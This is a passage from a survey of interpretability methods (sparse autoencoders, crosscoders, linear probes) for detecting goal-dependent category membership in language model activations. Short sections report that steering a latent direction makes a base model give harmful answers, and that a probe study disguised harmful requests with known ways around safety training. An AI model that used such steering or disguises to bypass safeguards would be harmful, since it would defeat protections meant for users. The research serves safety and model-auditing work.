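On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, tree SAEs found many more pairs that met both conditions than other designs. This is partly expected, because the design enforces the first condition and encourages the second. On absorption and splitting, tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and much better than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. The main drawback was that many latents never fired. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the tree's rigidity and suggest replacing the all-or-nothing condition with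 a softer one.

Costa and colleagues (2025) proposed a matching-pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains, so later latents can refine earlier ones. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the method recovered the structure well. On GPT-2 small, however, Cao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations best of the designs they tested but did worse than TopK on both splitting and absorption. Its latents were also harder to interpret.

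### Taking latents apart again

The designs described so far try to learn good parts from the start. Leask and colleagues instead split existing latents into parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on a dictionary's decoder directions. For example, a "red triangle" latent might split into "red" and "triangle".

A meta-SAE only describes the latents it is given, though. Even if it recovered the flag v from latents for goal-item pairs, those latents would not fire for a new goal. A researcher would have to take v from the meta-SAE and look for it directly in the activations, and would still need labelled cases to check it.

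Another approach keeps the latents that seem to matter and relearns the rest. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this over seven rounds of training on Gemma 2 2B. After each round, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest group affected next-token prediction by multiplying the latent's value by the gradient of the model's loss along its decoder direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect, fixed the directions of those latents' encoder rows, and retrained everything else from scratch.

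The last two rounds had 197 latents in common. When the researchers trained a new SAE with these latents' encoder directions, it kept using them, whereas an SAE given the same number of random directions almost stopped using those. New SAEs built around the 197 also did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including absorption. However, the repeated training took more compute, and interpretability fell sharply when few latents were active.

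This is a sensible way to favour latents that the model relies on, which is one requirement for capture, but it could easily discard a membership latent. The researchers scored each latent by the 99th percentile of its estimated effect across the sampled tokens. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens would score zero, however important it was when it fired. Lists of candidates for a goal are probably too rare in web text for a membership latent to fire that often.

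### Categories that cut across a tree

A hierarchy of general and specific latents suits concepts such as birds and robins. A robin is a bird in every prompt, so a "robin" latent can be placed under a "bird" latent. Membership in a goal-derived category, however, changes with the goal. An album is always a keepsake, but it is something to take only under some goals.

In a tree SAE, the "album" latent could therefore be a child of "keepsake" but not of "member". Suppose a set of prompts mentions the album under 50 goals, and it fits five of them. A "member" latent would then be active on only 10% of the album's appearances. If "member" were the parent, the "album" latent would have to stay off the other 90% of the time, and the SAE would reconstruct the album badly. If "member" were instead a child of "album", it could fire only on albums, so each item would need its own "member" latent.

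The tree could include a membership flag if "member" sat at the top with no parent. "Album" could then sit elsewhere in the tree, and the two could fire together or separately. But the tree's links would contribute nothing, and the dictionary would need the same independent latent that an ordinary SAE does. The other designs place fewer restrictions on which latents can fire together. Matryoshka and C²R might help an SAE keep a flag that the model already has, but this is a prediction, because the evidence for them comes mostly from fixed concepts such as first letters.

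None of these designs does much to make an SAE learn a flag that the model doesn't have. The tree SAE comes closest, because its rule for parents and children is a simple form of multiplication. Suppose the activation is only a sum of goal and item, so that no ordinary latent with a fixed threshold can pick out the members. A tree SAE could still have a "fire" latent with a child for irreplaceable things, and a "hike" latent with a child for things useful outdoors. The first child would activate on the album only in the fire scenario, and the second would activate on the bottle only in the hike scenario.

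This would work for new items but not for a new goal, like a router with a separate expert for each kind of goal. Training also gives little reason to learn such children, because one ordinary latent for irreplaceable things can reconstruct that property under every goal, while the tree would need a copy of the latent for each goal where that property matters.

A more flexible dictionary could multiply each criterion in the goal by the matching property of the item, as attention heads can. It could then handle new goals made from familiar criteria. But it might compute membership that the model itself had not computed, as a dictionary with its own attention layer might, so its results would need a causal test.

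### Whether there are stable parts to find

All these methods assume that activations have a correct set of parts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) worked out what should follow from this assumption. They suppose that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and call the features on the list atomic. If these features occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

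This result suggests that the earlier example probably exaggerates the pressure to break up a flag. In that example, one latent per pairing of goal and item had a lower penalty than separate latents. The paired latents reconstructed every activation exactly because the goal, item and flag always had strength 1. If the strengths varied independently, a single fixed direction could no longer match "album in a fire" each time, and separate latents would be more accurate.

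The theorem doesn't fully apply to a membership flag, though, because it requires every combination of features to occur. The combination "fire, bottle and flag" never occurs, since a bottle isn't something to save from a fire.

A second theorem predicts that SAEs too small to hold every feature still recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs also recover less common ones. It assumes that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. A flag for a shifting concept easily meets this assumption. In the bottle examples, the fire goal occurs without the flag in the fire, and the flag occurs without the fire goal on the hike. A third theorem extends the prediction to features that occur only when a more general one does. It implies that a general latent that disappears as SAEs get larger should return at still larger sizes, if the number of active latents is suitable.

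Peng and colleagues tested these predictions using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. For three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general latents became worse as the dictionary grew and then improved again, as the theory predicted.

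These results suggest that a general latent that seems to have split might return in a much larger dictionary. But the hierarchies were again fixed, and a single vector for a whole text has no separate positions for marking the album as a member and the bottle as a non-member. The theory also takes the list of features as given, so it predicts when an SAE should find an existing membership flag, not whether the model has one. Training SAEs of many sizes on the activations of listed items, with the goal stated first, would test both. If the model has a common flag, a latent for it should appear at some size and persist or return in larger dictionaries.

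## Can crosscoders separate what contexts share from what they change?

An ordinary SAE processes the album's activations in prompts about a fire and a hike as two unrelated examples. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that reconstructs several versions of the same input together, which should help it separate what they share from what differs. So far, researchers have mainly used crosscoders to compare layers and models. If the versions were instead the same item under two goals, the item's own features should be shared, and its category membership should be part of the difference.

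### One code and several decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a preliminary note from Anthropic. Call each version of the input a view. With two views, A and B, a crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A z + b_A

x̂_B = D_B z + b_B

Both views contribute to a single list of latent values z, called the code. Each latent then has two decoder directions, dᴬ and dᴮ, one for each reconstruction. Training minimises

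L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ × (sum over latents of z(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖))

where ‖d‖ is the length of a decoder direction. After training, researchers can compare these lengths using the relative decoder norm:

r = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A latent with r near 0.5 contributes to both views. If r is close to 1 or 0, the latent contributes to only one view, and researchers call it exclusive.

The penalty encourages exclusive latents because it adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two views. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in view A and none in view B. Adding a direction of length 0.1 in view B would slightly improve the reconstruction, but it would raise the total length from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would rise only to about 1.005, so the penalty would do little to remove the second direction.

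Lindsey and colleagues built the crosscoder partly because a feature often persists through many layers, so separate SAEs must relearn it at each one. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 SAEs with the same total number of latents. But when the training budget was large, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, and their directions often changed substantially from layer to layer.

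An earlier method by Yun and colleagues matched features across layers by their direction. A crosscoder matches features by the inputs that activate them and allows their direction to change. That matching rule is a poor fit for a membership flag, whose direction stays the same while the items that carry it change.

Crosscoders across layers might still help locate where a model computes membership. Lindsey and colleagues trained one whose encoder read the activation before a feed-forward block and whose decoders reconstructed both that activation and the block's output. Some latents contributed only to the output, which suggests that the block had just computed them. One of these fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind. A membership flag computed by the block could also appear as an output-only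 latent. However, if the activation before the block is only a sum of goal and item, the encoder would also have to read the block's output to detect the flag.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how latents combine inside these blocks. In a crosscoder with 17 views of a small story-writing model, the latent that contributed most to a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the latents' total contribution on average. A neuron that combines a goal with an item would also need contributions from several latents, so this measure could help researchers look for such neurons.

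### Latents that only looked exclusive

Comparing two models is closer to comparing two goals, because the aim is to find what has changed. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with those near 0 or 1 exclusive to one model and those near 0.5 shared by both. But the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. They fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

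Experiments on artificial data suggested a reason. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models. So shared latents take priority when the dictionary is too small for every feature, and an exclusive latent has to cover several things to be worth including.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the original L1 penalty, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them represented something also present in the base model. They identified two causes.

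They call the first complete shrinkage. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty can remove a direction that is weak in the activation, but a crosscoder's penalty can remove it from only one view. If λ is 0.5, for example, a feature with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model loses its base direction. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the feature becomes part of the reconstruction error.

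The second cause, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature into two exclusive latents. A single latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 when its value is 1. Two latents with the same direction, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 each at the same value. The total penalty and the reconstructions are the same in both cases, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

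To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each apparently exclusive latent's chat direction and found the multiple β of its contribution that best matched the base activations. They did the same for the chat activations and calculated

ν = β_base / β_chat

If ν is near 0, the latent is probably specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, the feature is about equally present in both models. The paper calculates two more ratios to identify the cause. The error ratio compares how well the latent matches what the rest of the crosscoder fails to reconstruct in each model, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio compares how well the latent matches each model's reconstruction, and a high value indicates latent decoupling.

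The researchers also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which reduces complete shrinkage because it doesn't penalize the length of decoder directions. Its limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, because a pair of exclusive latents counts twice toward the limit and a shared latent only once. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6, which the researchers counted as falsely exclusive.

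| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none found |

The BatchTopK latents also mattered more to the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half by norm. They added each half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's usual output, while the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not predict which latents mattered, but the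 ratios did.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. When Minder and colleagues let each model select its active latents separately, they found more exclusive latents but also more decoupling, so they kept the original version.

### Newer designs for finding differences

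The bias towards shared latents matters most when the difference is small, as it was in the medical comparison. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one specific belief or behaviour. They set aside 20% of the latents for shared features and used the other 80% to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

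L_Δ = ‖(x_B − x_A) − (D_B − D_A)z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ is the code with the shared latents set to zero. They also had both models write replies to the same prompts, then gave every reply to both models. This produced more text in which the effects of fine-tuning would show.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models, including one with a false belief about baking and several trained on harmful advice. They counted a success when a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the examples that activated it most strongly matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts). When they compared two identical models, every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506,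 so the design didn't seem to produce false differences.

For the models trained on harmful advice, adding the main latent's direction to the base model made it give harmful answers too. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model already had the direction and that fine-tuning activated it. This resembles a shifting concept, because the direction stays the same while the inputs that activate it change.

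In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different architectures. Their design divides the dictionary into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents. On artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false ones. Exclusive features appeared later in training than shared ones in every design they tested, although theirs shortened the delay.

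Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. They found a latent in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, and the Llama latent in two. But most of the latents assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by causal tests.

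They also had trouble with "mirror features" when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had similarly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in both models, and the ones they could interpret fired in similar contexts. Mirror features could also be a problem when comparing two prompts given to the same model, since these are even more alike than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

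### The album and the bottle as paired views

None of these studies used goals as views, so we infer what a crosscoder would do with them from its equations. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a researcher puts the same list after two goals, saving things from a fire and packing for a hike. Each item then has two activations, one per prompt. The fire's direction is the same in every activation from the first prompt, so the constants b_A can reconstruct it. The constants b_B can do the same for the hike. If the model adds a membership flag v, the latents have to reconstruct the following.

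| Item | Fire prompt | Hike prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Photo album | album + v | album |
| Water bottle | bottle | bottle + v |
| Phone | phone + v | phone + v |

A shared latent can represent each item, but a single latent cannot represent the flag separately from the items. The latent has one value for the album, and that value multiplies its decoder directions for both prompts. If it adds v to the album in the fire prompt and nothing to the album in the hike prompt, its direction for the hike prompt must be zero, so it can't add v to the bottle in that prompt.

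The crosscoder therefore needs an exclusive latent for each prompt. The fire latent has the direction v in the first view and zero in the second, and the hike latent has the reverse. The fire latent means "something to save from a fire", and its members no longer change. The only sign that the two latents represent the same concept is that their directions match.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in artificial data. They gave two models a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. The crosscoder learned exclusive latents for features that were rarely active in both models, and it learned a similar number for each model.

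But the crosscoder might merge the flag with the items. The album always fits the fire goal and never the hike goal, so an album latent could have the direction album + v in the fire view and album alone in the hike view. Merging lowers the penalty, as it does with latents for pairings in an ordinary SAE. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, three possible dictionaries compare as follows.

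| Dictionary | Album or bottle: penalty | Active latents | Phone: penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared items, two exclusive flags | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Shared items, two exclusive flags and a shared flag | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Flag merged into each item's latent | 2.41 | 1 | 2.83 | 1 |

Both L1 and BatchTopK would favour merging if the dictionary had enough latents for all the items. The flag would then appear only as a change in the album latent's direction, with a cosine of about 0.71 between its hike and fire directions. A researcher who looked only for exclusive latents would miss it. She could still find v by subtracting the album latent's hike direction from its fire direction, then checking whether subtracting the bottle latent's fire direction from its hike direction gives the same result.

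Even if the flag does stay separate, the phone raises another problem. With L1, the crosscoder could represent the phone's membership with both exclusive latents or with a third, shared latent. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because only one latent has to be active instead of two. That helps when comparing models, but here the fire latent would no longer fire on something people would certainly save from a fire. Two exclusive latents that both fire on the phone would be easier to use, even though Minder and colleagues would count them as decoupled.

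### A real shift or a training artefact

The two exclusive latents for membership look the same as latents produced by latent decoupling. Suppose the model also has a feature for valuable things, which is equally strong in both prompts. L1 training could split it into a fire latent and a hike latent with the same direction. Their relative norms would be 1 and 0, as they are for membership, even though the value feature is the same in both prompts.

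The two latents fire on the same items if decoupling has split a feature that is the same in both prompts, but on mostly different items if membership has really shifted.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder in which one latent looked exclusive to the chat model, the other looked exclusive to the base model, and their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they took the inputs on which at least one latent fired strongly and calculated the share on which the other was weak. This score is 0 if the two always fire strongly together and 1 if they never do. In about 60% of the pairs, the latents mainly fired in different contexts, and some pairs scored close to 1. The researchers conclude that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

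These pairs are the closest evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a direction that stays fixed while the inputs it applies to change. They disappeared with BatchTopK, where no chat-only latent had a close match among the base-only or shared latents. BatchTopK may have removed artefacts, but it may also have hidden some real shifts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder has no built-in way to distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs.

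For goals, the test works best when the two sets of members are very different. A hypothetical list could have 30 members under each goal, with latents that fire perfectly on them.

| Members common to both goals | Share of strong inputs where only one latent fires | ν for the fire latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 30 of 30 | 0 | 1 |

ν is the share of the fire latent's items that also carry the flag in the hike prompt. With 10 shared members, both measures indicate a real shift. With 27, which a fire and a flood might share, the check used for fine-tuned models would reject the latent even though each goal would have three members the other lacked. A researcher should therefore start with goals that share few members, then look at the items on which the two latents disagree.

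### The cost of adding goals

A crosscoder that compares two goals needs paired prompts. Researchers comparing two models can give both the same ordinary text, but to compare two goals, they have to write each list of items twice, once after each goal. The paired prompts should also match in length and style, or the latents exclusive to one goal may reflect differences in wording rather than in the goal. Temporal Feature Analysis doesn't need paired prompts because it works on single texts, separating what earlier text predicts from what is new.

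The number of views is a harder problem, because 50 goals require 50 encoders and 50 decoders if each goal has its own view. Lindsey and colleagues note that training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training a separate SAE for each view, if each SAE has as many latents as the crosscoder. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model during training, which also involves many views, but a researcher can choose the snapshots in advance.

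The crosscoder would have no encoder or decoder for a new goal, such as choosing things for a time capsule. The latents for fires and hikes would therefore fail the second requirement of capture, that they work in contexts not used to choose them. The direction v might still work. If the exclusive latents for 50 goals all pointed in the same direction, that would be good evidence of a common flag, and the researcher could look for that flag in the time capsule prompt without the crosscoder.

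She could also keep only two views and use a different pair of goals in them each time. One exclusive latent could then mean "fits the goal in the first prompt", whatever that goal was. But the encoder would only need to read v from the first activation, and an ordinary SAE latent could do that too.

### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract one activation from the other before training. In the example, subtracting the hike prompt's activation from the fire prompt's removes each item's own direction. This leaves the difference between the two goals, which is the same for every item, plus v for the album, −v for the bottle and nothing more for the phone. A single direction can describe the change for both the album and the bottle, although an SAE would need a pair of opposed latents to represent it. The number of views also stays at two however many goals there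 are.

If each activation is only the sum of a goal part and an item part, the subtraction gives the same result for every item, and no dictionary can recover membership from it. Even when the activations also contain a membership flag, items that fit both goals, like the phone, have the same difference as items that fit neither, like a piece of rubbish. The latents can therefore show which items change status but not the full list of members under either goal.

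Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method of this kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of inputs where one or more concepts change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared it with several SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and measured how closely the best latent for each concept followed its label.

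Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or nearly the best of the unsupervised methods. They still performed well when Mueller and colleagues made two concepts occur together increasingly often in the training data, even when the concepts always occurred together. That could be useful for goals, because some items fit a familiar goal nearly every time it comes up.

The SAEs were less successful at capturing each concept in a single latent. Across the designs, most latents followed only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. Classifiers generally needed about ten latents to reach their full accuracy, and changing the top latent for one concept often affected other concepts too.

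None of the studies of crosscoders or sparse shift autoencoders described here changed the goal while keeping the items the same. The closest cases are pairs of sentences that differ in sentiment or tense, which a reader can identify from the words. When the goal changes but the item, such as a photo album, stays the same, the method would have to find a change in how the model represents that item.

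## Do latents detect shifting concepts as well as probes trained on labels?

A crosscoder needs matched prompts for every goal, but researchers with labelled examples can make a simpler comparison. They train a linear probe to separate members from non-members, then check whether a small set of SAE latents does as well on the same activations. If only the probe succeeds, the model's activations contain the information, but the SAE has either lost it or spread it across many latents.

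This works best when she trains on some goals and tests on others, because the four views then predict different results.

| Probe on familiar goals | Probe on new goals | A few latents on new goals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeed | The model has a common flag, and the dictionary found it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail | The model has a common flag, but SAE training broke it up or missed it |
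| Succeeds | Fails | Fail | The direction that marks members depends on the context |
| Fails | Fails | Fail | The model computes membership at another token, if at all |

The factuality probes that flipped during a conversation resemble the third row. The image experiments by Song and colleagues suggest one of the first two rows, but they didn't use an SAE, so they can't show which.

### How a probe can mislead

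A probe can pick up anything that separates its labels, including the identity of the item. Suppose "album" appears in 20 training prompts and fits the goal in 18 of them. A probe that only detects the word can label 90% of those prompts correctly without any information about the goal.

In a balanced design, every item fits half of the goals and every goal fits half of the items. Any score that just adds an item part to a goal part then has the same average for members and non-members, so it can't fully separate them, but it can still do fairly well. In the example of the album and the bottle, a threshold on the sum gets three of the four pairings right, so 75% accuracy there would not be evidence that the score detects membership. Holding out whole goals and items gives a stricter test.

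Probes can also learn surface cues instead of the intended concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. In an early version of their data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They noticed the problem because one of the best SAE latents seemed to respond to question marks. A probe's direction doesn't come with a description of what it responds to, and the researchers doubt they would have caught the error with probes alone.

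### When the members stay the same

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks and recorded activations, mainly from Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each prompt. For each task, they ranked latents by

|average of z on positive examples − average of z on negative examples|

where z is the latent's value. They then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 latents. The five baselines used the activations directly and ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network.

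They tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who always picks the method that does best on validation data. The researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce, when one class was much larger than the other, or when up to half of the labels were wrong. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

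Most of these concepts, such as athletes who play basketball or places in Manhattan, have a fixed set of members. Latents could still fail to detect them when the text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the text was translated into French, the latent's AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

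In a few tasks, the concept's members do change with the prompt. One task is to decide whether a sentence answers the question it is paired with, so the same sentence can count as an answer to one question but not to another. The SAE probe generalised poorly here too. Cutting it from eight latents to the one that a language model judged most relevant raised its AUC on new kinds of examples by 0.052, so some of the other latents were probably responding to accidental cues.

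The way Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents would easily find an intact membership flag, since one latent would fire on every member. It would do badly if the flag were split across many latents. In the earlier example with 50 goals and 40 items, half of the 2,000 pairings are members. If each pairing had its own latent, 16 latents could cover at most 1.6% of the members. If each goal had its own latent, 16 latents could cover 32%, and 128 could cover all 50 goals but not any new goals. A score that climbs slowly as a researcher adds latents is therefore a hint that the concept is split.

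One result favours latents. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. A probe trained on labels can learn the labellers' mistakes, and people can disagree about what belongs in a goal-derived category, as Barsalou's students did. But when the researchers flipped labels at random, SAE probes had no such advantage on average.

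### Matches that happen by luck

A large dictionary may contain a good match for a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with three versions that stayed partly random. One froze the decoder directions at random values, another froze the encoder rows, and the third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above.

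These baselines scored 0.69 at detecting a labelled concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs. On a test that edits one fact about a place while leaving others unchanged, the baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs scored 0.72. The detection test used only fixed concepts, such as professions, languages and news topics.

The version with movable directions can still learn a good deal, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. On the editing test, the fully frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, clearly worse than the trained SAE at about 0.72–0.74. But on detection, both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. Detection scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned a concept.

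An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so if a test uses only a few goals, some latent could easily fire on the right items by chance. A researcher who finds a "member" latent could repeat the search on an SAE with a frozen decoder to see how good a match she would get without learned directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Every design recovered mostly the most common features. SAEs may therefore miss a membership flag, which is probably rare in ordinary text. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

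### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Mueller and colleagues studied voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The wording of each sentence determined all four, so the set of sentences each concept covered did not change with the goal or prompt. Linear probes followed the labels much more closely than the best latents did, unless two of the concepts nearly always occurred together in the training data. The researchers recommend methods that use labels to anyone who knows in advance which concepts they want. Even a latent that does match a concept may be of little use for changing behaviour.

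They then increased the best latent for each concept and measured its selectivity:

selectivity = change in the intended concept / sum of the changes in unrelated concepts

For a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.45 when the concepts were weakly correlated in the training data. At that score, the unrelated changes add up to about 2.2 times the intended one, although the sum covers seven to nine possible values of the other concepts. Changing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between latents doesn't explain the side effects. Someone who turns off a "member" latent would therefore need to check that the model drops the item because it no longer counts as a member, rather than because the topic or tone also changed.

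A concept often needs several latents, as feature splitting would predict. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that parts of speech match structured groups of latents. A word's part of speech can change with the sentence, as when "man" is a verb in "The old man the boat", so parts of speech are concepts whose members shift. They are a mild case, though, because there are only a few of them and they are the same in every text.

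### Harmful intent

A request for something dangerous stops being harmful if the user only wants its words counted. Smith and colleagues included cases like this in their data, so harmful intent is a better test of shifting concepts than most of the tasks above.

Their 4,046 training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Some harmless prompts contained the text of a harmful request but asked the model to count the request's words or ignore it. They also disguised some harmful requests using known ways of getting round a model's safety training. The final test used 3,850 prompts, with new collections, new disguises and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals or listing synonyms.

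A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts like the training ones and 0.999 on the final test. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Small groups of latents came close to the probe on familiar kinds of prompts but fell further behind on the final test. The researchers had expected the opposite because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

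To test whether the dictionary held the information, they trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.048 lower on the final test. So the SAE had failed to reconstruct some of the information that the original probes used, and no grouping of its latents could recover it.

This result resembles the second row of the table, where the model has a common flag that the dictionary misses. But Smith and colleagues also consider that the model may have no simple feature for harmful intent, and that the probe may combine many different cues. If so, an SAE could represent the model's concepts accurately and still have no latent for harmful intent. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results.

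The purpose also changes less in this study than it does between a fire and a hike. The criterion is always whether the user wants something harmful, and the final test added only two new harmless tasks. Each label also applies to a whole prompt, so a detector never had to distinguish two items on one list.

### Whether a passage answers a question

Whether a question can be answered depends on the passage that comes with it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model detect when a passage contains the answer. They selected individual latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions. At layer 31, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for linear probes.

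They then tried the same latents and probes on other kinds of questions. In one set, the prompt gives values for some variables and ends with a calculation. For example, if it gives only n and v, "n / v" can be answered but "n * t" can't. Several latents chosen on SQuAD did well on this set, as did the probe. This nearly meets the second requirement of capture, since the latents kept working in a very different context. However, the latents might respond only to a symbol that hasn't appeared before, and this experiment didn't test whether the model relies on them.

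Other transfers were less successful. The latents did badly on yes/no questions about passages. The probe did badly on questions about whether the model knows a celebrity's age, although a few latents did well. The celebrity task may involve a different concept, because the answer depends on what the model learned in training rather than on the passage.

An earlier layer had good latents for several of these tasks, but a search on SQuAD didn't find them. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other tasks. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is partly responsible. But the probes also transferred unevenly, so the model itself may have several features for answerability and no common one.

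### The test that is missing

No published study seems to have tested SAE latents directly on goal-derived or ad hoc categories. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compares latents with human categories such as birds, whose members stay the same. Hoang and colleagues used prompts that set up their own mappings and varied the query while keeping each mapping fixed, but they weren't looking for latents that mark category members. The studies of harmful intent and answerability have labels that change with the context, but each study uses only one criterion.

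### Finding goals that nobody has labelled

All of these comparisons begin with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are weakest in this setting. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, so a detector built on latents starts at a disadvantage. They think SAEs are more useful when a researcher doesn't know which concept will answer her question.

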